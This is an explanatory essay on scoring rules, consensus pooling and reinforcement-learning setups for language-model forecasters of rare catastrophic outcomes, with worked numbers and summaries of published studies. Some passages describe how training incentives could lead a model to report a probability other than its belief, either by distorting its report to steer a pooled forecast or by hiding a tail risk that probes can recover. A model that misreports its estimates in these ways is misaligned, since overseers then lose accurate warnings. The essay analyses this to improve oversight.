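# How aggregation rules change whether AI forecasters model rare catastrophic outcomes

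## Tail forecasts, scores and the pull toward consensus

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1. Large language models now make such forecasts routinely. Asked, for example, whether a central bank will raise interest rates in September, a model searches for news, reasons in text and gives a probability. Developers can train the model by comparing its probabilities with what happened and rewarding the more accurate ones.

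People who run forecasting systems usually average several models or pull a model's forecast toward the price on a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. This often helps. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four language models on 144 market questions that opened in September 2026, scoring them by squared error, where lower is better. The average of the four models scored 0.219, an equal blend of that average and the market price scored 0.189, and the market price alone scored 0.176. These results give an overseer good reason to lean on the consensus. However, the benchmark left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, so its scores come from questions that were still fairly open and are weak evidence about rare events.

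The pull toward consensus could do harm in forecasts of rare events. A tail outcome is one that a sound forecast gives a small probability, and severe tail outcomes matter most here. If one model has found evidence of danger that the others missed, averaging weakens the warning, though the overseer can see this and reverse it. A less visible effect is possible if the overseer also trains the model on the averaged result, which may leave the model with no incentive to estimate the rare outcome's probability at all. Whether this happens depends on where the consensus enters the training.

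One example serves throughout. A model's information supports a 2% probability of a catastrophe within the year, its peers put the figure at 0.1%, and the overseer gives the two sides equal weight. Five terms describe the situation:

- The belief, b, is the probability the model would give if it reported exactly what its information supports. Here b = 2%.
- The report, r, is the probability the model actually outputs.
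- The consensus, c, is the forecast toward which the overseer pulls the report: a peer average, an ensemble forecast or a market price. Here c = 0.1%.
- The shrinkage weight, λ, is the share of the final forecast that the overseer gives to the consensus, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Here λ = 0.5.
- The pooled forecast, q, is the result of combining report and consensus.

An ordinary weighted average gives q = (1 − λ)r + λc. If the model reports its belief, the pooled forecast is 1.05%, about half the probability the model's information supports. Other averaging methods give different figures.

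### Scores that make honesty the best policy

A catastrophe either happens or it does not, so a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 2% was right. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number, which training can then use as a reward. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a natural-looking rule that fails because it scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. In the running example, a model that believes the risk is 2% would score 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.961 on average if it reported 2%, but 0.98 if it reported zero, so the rule would reward it for reporting that the catastrophe cannot happen.

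A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. Scores can be defined as rewards or penalties; here they are penalties, and the training reward is the negative of the score.

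Brier's own rule is the squared difference between report and outcome, (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two lines show that it is strictly proper. The expected penalty for a model with belief b is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r²
= (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The report does not affect the second term, and the first term is zero only at r = b.

The log score gives a penalty of −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it treats small probabilities very differently. If the catastrophe happens, the Brier penalties for models that reported 2% and 0.1% are nearly the same, at 0.960 and 0.998, while the log penalties are 3.9 and 6.9. Neyman therefore recommends the log score to anyone who cares about distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

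Many severe risks are quantities, such as deaths in an epidemic, metres of flood water or losses in a crash. For these, a forecaster reports a distribution, F, where F(x) is the probability that the quantity is at most x. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) computes the Brier score for the event "the quantity is at most x" at each threshold x, then integrates over all thresholds. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and that meteorologists use it more than any other score for real-valued variables. The tail's contribution to the score comes from the far thresholds, where F(x) is close to 1.

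Propriety determines which report scores best on average, but not how much reward is at stake or what a model learns from a limited number of questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model under five strictly proper scores and obtained forecasters with noticeably different calibration.

### How a language model learns to forecast

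The current training method is reinforcement learning on resolved questions. The model makes forecasts, and once the outcomes are known, training makes the reasoning that led to better-scoring forecasts more likely. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. Qwen3-32B received only material published before each question's cutoff date, and a separate, frozen language model determined the outcome from later articles. For each question, Qwen3-32B wrote four chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Each probability earned a reward equal to its log score with the sign reversed, and training made chains more likely if their reward was above the average of the four.

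Training on outcomes lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, a 27% improvement, on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus that were not used in training. It also halved the calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239.

The method compares forecasts within each group by subtracting the group's average *reward*, so it does not penalize a forecast for being far from the others or pull it toward consensus. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged. They used the Brier score to train a forecaster that searches for its own evidence.

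Two common additions do change the incentive. Standard versions of the method also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and Ye and colleagues show that this shifts the probability that training favours. In the running example, if the sampled reports cluster closely around 2%, the rewards spread about 49 times more widely when the catastrophe happens than when it does not. By their formula for large groups, the division then shrinks the weight of the catastrophe by the same factor, and the favoured report drops from 2% to about 0.04%. This happens without any consensus, so researchers studying consensus training have to rule it out before they attribute a missing tail to the consensus.

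The other addition is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out of their comparison of scores because it makes the model trade forecast quality against closeness to the reference.

Limits on reports and filters on training questions also remove information about rare events before any reward is calculated. *Future-as-Label* restricts reports to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. The consensus in the running example is exactly at the lower limit, and the model cannot report that one event is a thousand times less likely than another if both are below it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the environment in which Ye and colleagues trained their model, removes events where the market already gave near-certain probability to the outcome that occurred. A catastrophe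 priced at 0.1% would be removed if it didn't happen but could remain if it did. Long shots would then come true more often among the remaining questions than they do in the world.

### Four places where consensus can enter

An overseer can add a consensus to this kind of training at four points. With the Brier score as the example, they lead to these rewards:

| Where the consensus enters | The model's reward |
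|---|---|
| After scoring | −(r − y)², with q computed only afterwards |
| Inside the score | −(q − y)² |
| As the target | −(r − c)², or the same with a blend of c and y in place of c |
| As a vote | 1 if a sampled answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0 |

*ForecastGym* made its market blends by pooling after scoring. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also averaged finished forecasts, and found on 1,610 questions that the mean or median of ten did substantially better than one chosen at random. If a developer trains a model on its own reports and pools them only later, pooling doesn't change the training incentive. Neither c nor λ appears in the reward, so the expected penalty is still (r − b)² + b(1 − b) and the best report is still 2%, even at λ = 1, where the overseer discards the model's forecast. The published figure is still too low, at 1.05% or less, but the model keeps its incentive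 to find and report the 2%.

This protection lasts only as long as the pooled forecast isn't used to train or select models. If an overseer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one whose pooled forecasts score best, that selection brings back the pull toward consensus.

When the overseer scores the pooled forecast, q, the model's report affects its reward only through q. This gives the model a reason for compensation, which means reporting something other than its belief so that q matches that belief. Published examples of this exact arrangement are hard to find. *FoodRL* (2025), a system for predicting food donations, comes close because it rewards an agent for the accuracy of a weighted sum of several predictions. But the agent chooses only the weights, and other models make the predictions, so it has no report of its own to distort.

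Using the consensus as a target is more common, and it is practical for developers because outcomes are slow and noisy. An event with a true probability of 2% fails to happen 49 times in 50, and one with a probability of 0.1% almost never happens, so a single outcome rarely helps tell the two apart. Market prices arrive daily and show finer differences in probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between outcome rewards and market rewards as a trade-off between variance and bias, since prices also reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

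Some developers therefore mix the two. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts how takeover deals end. Its training targets blend the outcome with a market-implied probability taken from seven days later. The market's weight starts at 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears resolution. The stated reason is that training on outcomes alone encourages overconfident, brittle forecasts. In the running example, a constant market weight of 0.3 would lower the average training target from 2% to 1.43%.

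*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using market prices as a second reward alongside outcomes, or adding a KL term between the model's predictions and the market's. It warns that a model trained on the market alone will find it hard to surpass the market. It also describes an earlier scheme that counted a prediction as correct if it lay between the market price and a point partway toward the outcome. For example, if the market stood at 60% and the event happened, a prediction between 60% and 75% counted as correct. Under such a rule, a forecast of 2% for a catastrophe that the market put at 0.1% could count as correct only if the catastrophe occurred.

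Voting as a reward comes from tasks such as mathematics, where developers may have no answer key. *TTVS* (2026) describes the usual method. The model answers the same question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and each sample earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. Other models can also supply the votes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a model to agree with a panel of peers raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for training on the true answers and 1.5 for training on agreement with its own majority. These are single estimates without error bars, and for a stronger model the two kinds of agreement did about equally well on mathematics. More basically, voting suits tail forecasting badly because the reward has no term for the difference between a 2% and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A model with either estimate would most often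 answer "no" when asked whether the catastrophe will happen.

### What a model represents, reports and is rewarded for

A model that reports a probability of 0.1% may still have the information that would support an estimate of 2%. Changing the training reward can alter a network's output without erasing what the network represents internally.

Researchers study the gap between a model's internal representations and its output with probes, small classifiers that read a frozen model's activations. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answer would prove correct. For an 8-billion-parameter forecaster trained by reinforcement learning, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. This is limited evidence of hidden knowledge, because the probe was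 trained on outcomes, which by itself tends to improve calibration, and it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a model without this forecasting training. Its probe also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than its stated confidence did, and the advantage remained when the researchers removed cases in which the model had already stated a probability midway through its reasoning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence of a gap, since linear probes could predict both a model's accuracy and its stated confidence, but from nearly unrelated directions in its activations. Both papers study confidence in an answer, and neither tests whether a model represents a small probability of disaster that it does not state.

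Whether a model represents a tail risk depends on what evidence it looked for. Ye and colleagues distinguish the probability that all the available evidence supports, the probability that the evidence the agent gathered supports (the belief b in the running example), and the probability the agent reports. They call the difference between the first two the information gap and the difference between the last two the reporting gap. A bad reward could therefore suppress the warning in two ways. The model might hold the evidence for 2% and report 0.1%, or it might never run the searches that would have moved it from 0.1% to 2%. The overseer sees 0.1% in both cases, but a probe could recover the 2% only if the model gathered the evidence.

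## What a scoring rule pays for getting a rare event right

A consensus can only weaken an existing incentive to model rare outcomes, so it matters how strong that incentive is without one. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But ignoring a small probability may worsen that score so little that training hardly corrects the omission. The size of the difference depends on the scoring rule.

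### The cost of reporting zero

Under the Brier score, a model that reports r instead of its belief b loses (r − b)² on average. It loses 0.0001 per question by reporting 0 for a 1% event, and 0.01, a hundred times as much, by reporting 60% for a 50% event. A model therefore gains far more by correcting ordinary errors than by learning that a 1% risk exists. In the running example, a model that reports the consensus of 0.1% instead of its belief of 2% loses 0.00036.

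So small a loss is hard to tell from luck. Suppose that n independent events each have probability b, and compare the penalties for reporting 0 and for reporting b. If an event doesn't happen, the report of 0 does better by b². If it happens, the report of 0 does worse by 1 − (1 − b)² = 2b − b². On average, reporting 0 loses

b(2b − b²) − (1 − b)b² = b².

The two possible differences are 2b apart, so their standard deviation is 2b√(b(1 − b)), and averaging over n questions divides this by √n. The loss stands two standard errors above zero when

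b² = 2 × 2b√(b(1 − b)/n), or n = 16(1 − b)/b.

This gives about 1,600 questions for 1% events and 16,000 for 0.1% events. A sample of that size has only about an even chance of showing a gap that large, and raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

The calculation uses the mean and variance of score differences that Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) derived in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. In both cases the sample contains about 16 events, and the thousands of non-events add little information. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations of a related problem, testing whether two variables are connected when one records a rare event. A larger sample did not make the tests more powerful if the number of events stayed fixed.

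If the true probability is 2%, it takes about 870 questions, including about 17 catastrophes, to distinguish a forecaster who says 2% from one who says 0.1%. No developer will have 17 real catastrophes of one kind. Training can still pool evidence from different questions, since a habit of rounding small risks down affects all of them, but the model must then generalize from minor rare events to severe ones. The questions also need to be independent, because fifty questions resolved by the same financial crisis provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones.

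Serafini and colleagues point out that, under the Brier score, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast above twice the true probability, because zero is closer to the truth. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of a 10% event, for which a forecast of zero beats a forecast of 25%, and concludes that the score cannot be trusted to choose between forecasts. That conclusion is too strong for training, where the model can always do better than both by reporting 10%. It is more justified when an overseer chooses between finished models, since a model that overestimates a 2% risk as 5% would score worse on average than one that always reports zero.

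### The log score and its floor

A weight function makes the difference between scores precise. For any smooth proper score on yes-or-no events, the expected loss from reporting r when the belief is b equals

∫ (b − t) ω(t) dt, taken from r to b,

where the weight ω(t) sets how much errors around the probability t matter. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. The log score has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches zero.

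In the running example, reporting 0.1% instead of 2% worsens the expected log score by 0.041. This is twice the penalty for reporting 60% for an even chance. Under the Brier score, it is about a twenty-eighth of that penalty. The 2% forecaster's advantage shows after about 420 questions under the log score, compared with 870 under the Brier score. Under the Brier score, the 2% forecaster beats the 0.1% forecaster only if catastrophes happen in more than 1.05% of cases, the midpoint of the two reports. Under the log score, the threshold is 0.64%.

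Under the log score, reporting zero for a possible event carries an infinite expected penalty. Training can't use infinite rewards, so developers clip the reports. In their comparison of scores, Turtel and colleagues clipped reports to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which caps the penalty at about 6.9. Reporting 0 for a 1% event then lowers the expected score by 0.014 compared with reporting 1%. For events rarer than 0.1%, forecasters have no incentive to report the true probability rather than zero, because every report at or below 0.001 gets the same score.

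A careless floor does more damage, because it can reward a model for reporting zero. Ye and colleagues note that a log score with a floor under the probabilities is no longer exactly proper. Suppose the floor of 0.001 applies only to the probability the model gave to whichever outcome occurred. A report of zero then earns a perfect score if the catastrophe doesn't happen and the capped penalty of 6.9 if it does. If the model's true belief is below about 0.27%, reporting zero has a better expected score than reporting that belief. Clipping the report at both ends, as Turtel and colleagues did, removes the reward for reporting zero, but all reports below the floor still get the same score.

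### The forecaster's dilemma

If forecasters are judged only on the disasters that happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. An overseer might want to judge them this way because the evidence comes from so few events. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the L'Aquila case to introduce this general problem. After the 2009 earthquake there killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public, and they were acquitted only in 2015.

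For a yes-or-no event, the best report under such a rule is 100%. Milder versions also distort forecasts. If training counts each catastrophe k times as heavily as each non-event, a forecaster who believes the probability is b gets the best expected Brier score by reporting kb/(kb + 1 − b). With b = 2% and k = 10, the best report is 17%. *Forecast-Dojo*'s filter on near-certain markets selects on outcomes in a similar way.

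Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with a quantity that has a predictable part and a random part. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part, an "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows the predictable part but shifts every forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the quantity. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
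|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

If an overseer scores only the cases with the largest outcomes, a forecaster who always predicts extreme outcomes will score best. Selecting cases by their forecasts avoids this problem, so the overseer can collect every forecast near 2% and check how many of the events happened.

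The last column shows a proper way to emphasize extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. It is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) on each threshold. For floods above five metres, for example, w(z) would be 1 above five metres and 0 below. The score stays proper because the overseer fixes the weights before the outcome is known, so it remains a sum of proper Brier scores. Every flood season counts, including those in which the water stays low. As *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out, the forecaster then pays for any probability it put above the threshold, so exaggeration has a cost.

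Developers can train on this score as well as evaluate with it. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) trained models with thresholds at the 80th and 90th percentiles of wind speed. This improved forecasts of strong winds but tended to reduce accuracy across the whole distribution. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) instead kept an ordinary score and added a penalty for tail miscalibration.

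Weighting makes tail errors count for more relative to ordinary errors, but it doesn't supply more extreme events to learn from. Multiplying a Brier score by 100 multiplies both the loss and the noise by 100. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could be used to distinguish a normal distribution from one with heavier tails. At extreme thresholds, the unweighted log score detected the difference more often than the weighted scores did. Statistical theory predicts this when one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, because the difference in log scores is then the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, on which the most powerful test is based.

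### Tails beyond every threshold

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove a stronger negative result in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Under any proper score with finite expected values, a forecast can have the wrong kind of tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The proof uses a mixture. Let G be the true distribution of deaths in an epidemic, and let F be a distribution with a heavier tail, meaning that extreme death tolls become incomparably more likely under F than under G as the toll grows. A forecaster reports (1 − λ)G + λF, where λ is a tiny share, perhaps one in a million. Far enough out, the F component dominates however small λ is, so the forecast has the wrong tail. But its expected score is worse than the best possible by at most

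λ/(1 − λ) × C,

where C is the expected loss from forecasting G when F is true. As λ shrinks, so does the loss. The argument also works in reverse, which is the more worrying direction for catastrophe forecasting. If the world contains the heavy-tailed component and the forecaster leaves it out, the expected loss is at most λC.

Asking forecasters to report the tail property directly doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no score makes the truth the single best report for quantities such as the largest possible value or the rate at which a heavy tail thins out. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to whole classes of scores, so an overseer can't avoid the problem by using several scores at once.

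Scores can still be useful for a fixed threshold. If the question is whether an epidemic will kill more than a million people, the Brier loss is still (r − b)², which is positive for every wrong report. The mixture forecast changes this probability by at most λ, so its score is nearly perfect because its answer is nearly right. The theorem concerns the shape of the tail beyond every threshold. Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme properties, such as a high quantile, are easier to score. An overseer who can specify the disaster in advance can therefore use a proper incentive, though it will be weak for rare disasters.

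Allen and colleagues recommend checking tail calibration separately. Their method tests whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the forecasts imply. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster who doubles every tail probability can still get the sizes of the excesses right. Both checks also need observed extremes, so they don't solve the shortage of data.

### Five proper scores on one language model

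Turtel and colleagues directly tested how the choice of score affects a language model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965, drawing five forecasts per question. They varied only the score, keeping the data, the number of training steps and the other settings the same. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector, and two scores from the "beta family", whose weight functions can emphasize chosen ranges of probability. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

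| Training score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five scoring rules improved the model's accuracy. They differed most clearly in calibration, where Beta(8,8) removed only a small part of the original error. Brier training at first produced a slightly better Brier score than log training, but not when the researchers repeated both with three random seeds. The averages were then 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training. Log training still had the lower average calibration error, at 0.043 against 0.066, though the individual runs overlapped.

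The study did not measure rare events separately, and its design couldn't have shown much about them. About 28% of the test questions resolved yes. The calibration measure sorted forecasts into ten bins, so reports of 0.1% and 2% both fell in the lowest bin. Even if all 965 test questions had concerned 1% events, that would have been too few for the expected increase in Brier loss from reporting zero instead of 1% to exceed two standard errors. Drawing five forecasts per question doesn't fix this, because each question still has only one outcome.

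The five scores also tested the far tail less than their labels suggest. Beta(2,8)'s weight function peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero as the probability does. If the weight functions are scaled to have the same total, reporting 0 instead of 1% for a 1% event adds less than a quarter as much expected penalty under Beta(2,8) as under the Brier score. Only the log score's weight rises steeply near zero, and the clipping limited that effect.

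### When the score reverses the ranking

The choice of score can also change which model an overseer would select. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared 29 language models from seven providers, ranking their capability with an index built from standard benchmarks. In one set of tasks, each model read a report on the state of a simulated game of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, and forecast later developments, such as the size of a civilization's treasury. The researchers used the Brier score for questions that asked for the probability of an event, and the CRPS for questions that asked for a distribution as five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

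On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy. On the distribution questions at the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). To check whether the question format explained the reversal, the researchers turned the same distributions into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome. On the four question types where declines were common, the correlation was +0.50 when these probabilities were scored with the single-threshold Brier score and −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with the CRPS.

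The problem occurred when fast growth suddenly ended. In 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, the correlation under the CRPS was −0.62. In a control with linear growth and similar drops, it was +0.61. More capable models recognized the growth and extended it further, so their 90th percentiles could be far above the outcome. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting Brazilian hyperinflation and mentioned that currency reform might stabilize prices, but then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

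One test used 1,339 seasons of measles data from US states between 1928 and 1962, without selecting the severe ones. For forecasts made sixteen weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.40 under the CRPS but positive under the Brier score at every threshold tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. The signs can differ because the CRPS also covers thresholds beyond those percentiles. If a forecast puts probability on absurdly large epidemics, the CRPS penalizes it over a very wide range of values.

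On average the models set their upper percentiles too low. On the measles data, outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile only 21% of the time, where 90% would be correct. More capable models set these percentiles higher and came closer to the correct rate, so these results don't show that capable models neglect the tail. The CRPS still ranked them lower because it penalizes larger misses more, and their overshoots were large enough to dominate the average score. The models never gave quantiles beyond the 90th percentile, so the study doesn't directly measure how they treat a 1% or 0.1% risk. An overseer who tests at one ordinary threshold can certify a model whose forecasts of extremes are very inaccurate.

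### A loss for very small probabilities

When the true probability is small, even the log score penalizes a tenfold overestimate about 4.8 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. Under the Brier score, the ratio is 100 to 1. An overseer who worries more about missed disasters than false alarms may want a rule that penalizes underestimates more heavily.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss that makes this balance adjustable. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses the weight function

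ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α).

The exponent α controls how steeply the weight rises as the probability approaches zero. At α = 1.5, tenfold errors in either direction receive about the same penalty, and above 1.5 underestimates receive the larger one. At α = 2, apart from the small effect of ε, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is about 4.8 times that for a tenfold overestimate, and the log score reverses this ratio. The shift ε keeps the loss finite for a report of zero without clipping. The loss remains strictly proper for any such choice of α and ε, so an overseer can penalize underestimates more heavily without rewarding exaggeration.

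Parulekar and Liu used the loss to evaluate methods that estimate how often a small language model will produce a particular word fragment over random inputs. They determined the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, from more than four billion samples per input distribution. Which method did best depended on α. At α = 1.5, a new sampling method with little bias came first on two of three models and tied on the other. At α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate came out ahead, because its errors were mostly overestimates, which the loss penalizes less than underestimates.

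The version of the loss used in these tests also weights each event by its true probability, so that a tenfold error counts about equally for a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-billion event. This weighting works in an experiment where the true probabilities are available. Nobody knows the true probability of a real catastrophe, so a developer could train only on the unweighted form, with the observed outcome in place of the true probability. Parulekar and Liu did not train a forecaster on the unweighted form.

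## What pooling does to a lone warning

Even if the model honestly reports 2%, the pooled forecast can vary widely depending on how the overseer combines the reports, and some methods can shrink the warning to almost nothing. A model trained on the pooled forecast may also change what it reports.

### Four ways to combine the same forecasts

The linear pool is the weighted average already used in the running example, which gives 1.05%.

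The logarithmic pool averages on the scale of odds. A probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 1 to 49, and 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. With equal weights, the pool takes the geometric mean of the two, which is 1 to √(49 × 999), or about 1 to 221. That is a probability of 0.45%. In general,

q/(1 − q) = (r/(1 − r))^(1 − λ) × (c/(1 − c))^λ.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into an ordinary weighted average of log-odds. With more than two outcomes, the overseer takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one.

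The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Suppose the consensus of 0.1% comes from nine peers who all report that figure, and the overseer treats the ten forecasts equally.

| Pool | Model and consensus, half the weight each | Model and nine peers, a tenth of the weight each |
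|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.05% | 0.29% |
| Logarithmic | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| Median | 1.05% (the midpoint) | 0.10% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one at each end | – | 0.10% |

The lone warning does not change the median or the trimmed mean. The median stays at 0.1% until five of the ten models report 2%. The trimmed mean rises to 0.34% when a second model reports 2%. This insensitivity also makes both methods attractive. If the tenth model malfunctioned and reported 90%, the linear pool would jump to 9.1%, while the median and the trimmed mean would stay at 0.1%.

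### The veto

If one member of a logarithmic pool reports zero, the pooled forecast is zero, whatever the others report. Neyman therefore defines the pool only for forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability. In a linear pool, a member with weight w who reports probability p keeps the pooled forecast at or above wp, so the lone 2% among ten equally weighted forecasts guarantees at least 0.2%.

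In a logarithmic pool, a report close to zero has nearly the same effect as a report of zero. If the consensus in the running example were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would fall only from 1.05% to 1.00%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.45% to 0.014%. Under the Brier score, a peer that rounds a 0.1% risk down to zero loses only one millionth of a point on average, but in a logarithmic pool the same rounding cancels everyone else's warning. Clipping reports so that none falls below 0.1%, as some developers do in training, removes this veto.

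The same difference appears when forecasters report whole distributions. Suppose nine give no probability to an epidemic killing more than a million people, and the tenth gives it 2%. With equal weights, the linear pool keeps that tail but shrinks it to 0.2%, while the logarithmic pool gives no probability to more than a million deaths.

### Which forecaster has the evidence

An overseer should sometimes want a veto. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed only 50%. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, because very low probabilities have more influence in that pool, and here they come from experts who looked under the beds.

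In the running example, the peers' figure is low because they haven't looked for evidence. Suppose that everyone started from a prior of 0.1%, the peers found nothing relevant, and the model then found evidence that is about 20 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That evidence justifies a forecast of 2%, and the peers have no evidence against it. The logarithmic pool averages the strength of the evidence and gives the peers' lack of evidence half the weight, so the factor of 20 shrinks to about 4.5.

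A wider disagreement shows the difference more clearly. If one forecaster estimates 0.1% and another 20%, the linear pool gives about 10% and the logarithmic pool about 1.6%. The logarithmic figure is better if the first forecaster has checked and nearly ruled the event out, but the linear figure is much closer to the truth if the second has found a real sign of danger that the first missed.

The log score can measure how serious each mistake is in the running example. If the true probability is 2%, the linear pool's expected penalty is 0.0034 above the best possible and the logarithmic pool's is 0.0145 above it. If the true probability is 0.1%, the linear pool's is 0.0072 above the best possible and the logarithmic pool's is 0.0020 above it. An overseer who thinks the model and its peers are equally likely to be exactly right should use the linear pool, because the chance of catastrophe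 is then the average of 2% and 0.1%.

### Matching the pool to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that each proper score has a natural pool of its own. The link is the forecaster's stake in the outcome, meaning how much better it scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, a report of r has a stake of

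r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1,

which rises in a straight line with r. Under the log score, the stake is ln r − ln(1 − r), the log-odds. The matching pool is the forecast whose stake equals the weighted average of the members' stakes. Averaging the Brier stakes gives the linear pool, and averaging the log stakes gives the logarithmic pool.

The matching pool beats its members' average score by the same amount whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. In the running example, the linear pool's Brier penalty is 0.00009 below the average of the two members' Brier penalties, and the logarithmic pool's log penalty is 0.0061 below the average of their log penalties.

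But the guarantee only compares the pool with the average member, while an overseer with one informed model wants to do as well as the best one. The log score also suits rare events better than the Brier score does, yet its matching pool cuts the lone warning to 0.45%. That pool makes much more sense if the peers worked out their 0.1% carefully than if they were trained under a score that barely penalized them for getting it wrong.

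Neyman and Roughgarden also show how an overseer can learn the members' weights from their records. For bounded scores such as the Brier score, the total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so the shortfall per question shrinks toward zero. Learning the weights could take a very long time for rare events, because the Brier score gives the informed model such a small advantage.

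### Extremizing

Averages can be too cautious when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips. Neither a linear nor a logarithmic pool can produce 3/4 from two forecasts of 2/3.

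Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from a starting point. Neyman uses the prior as the starting point. A common shortcut uses 50% instead and multiplies the pooled log-odds by a constant. *AIA Forecaster* sets that constant to √3, about 1.73, a value from later theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden.

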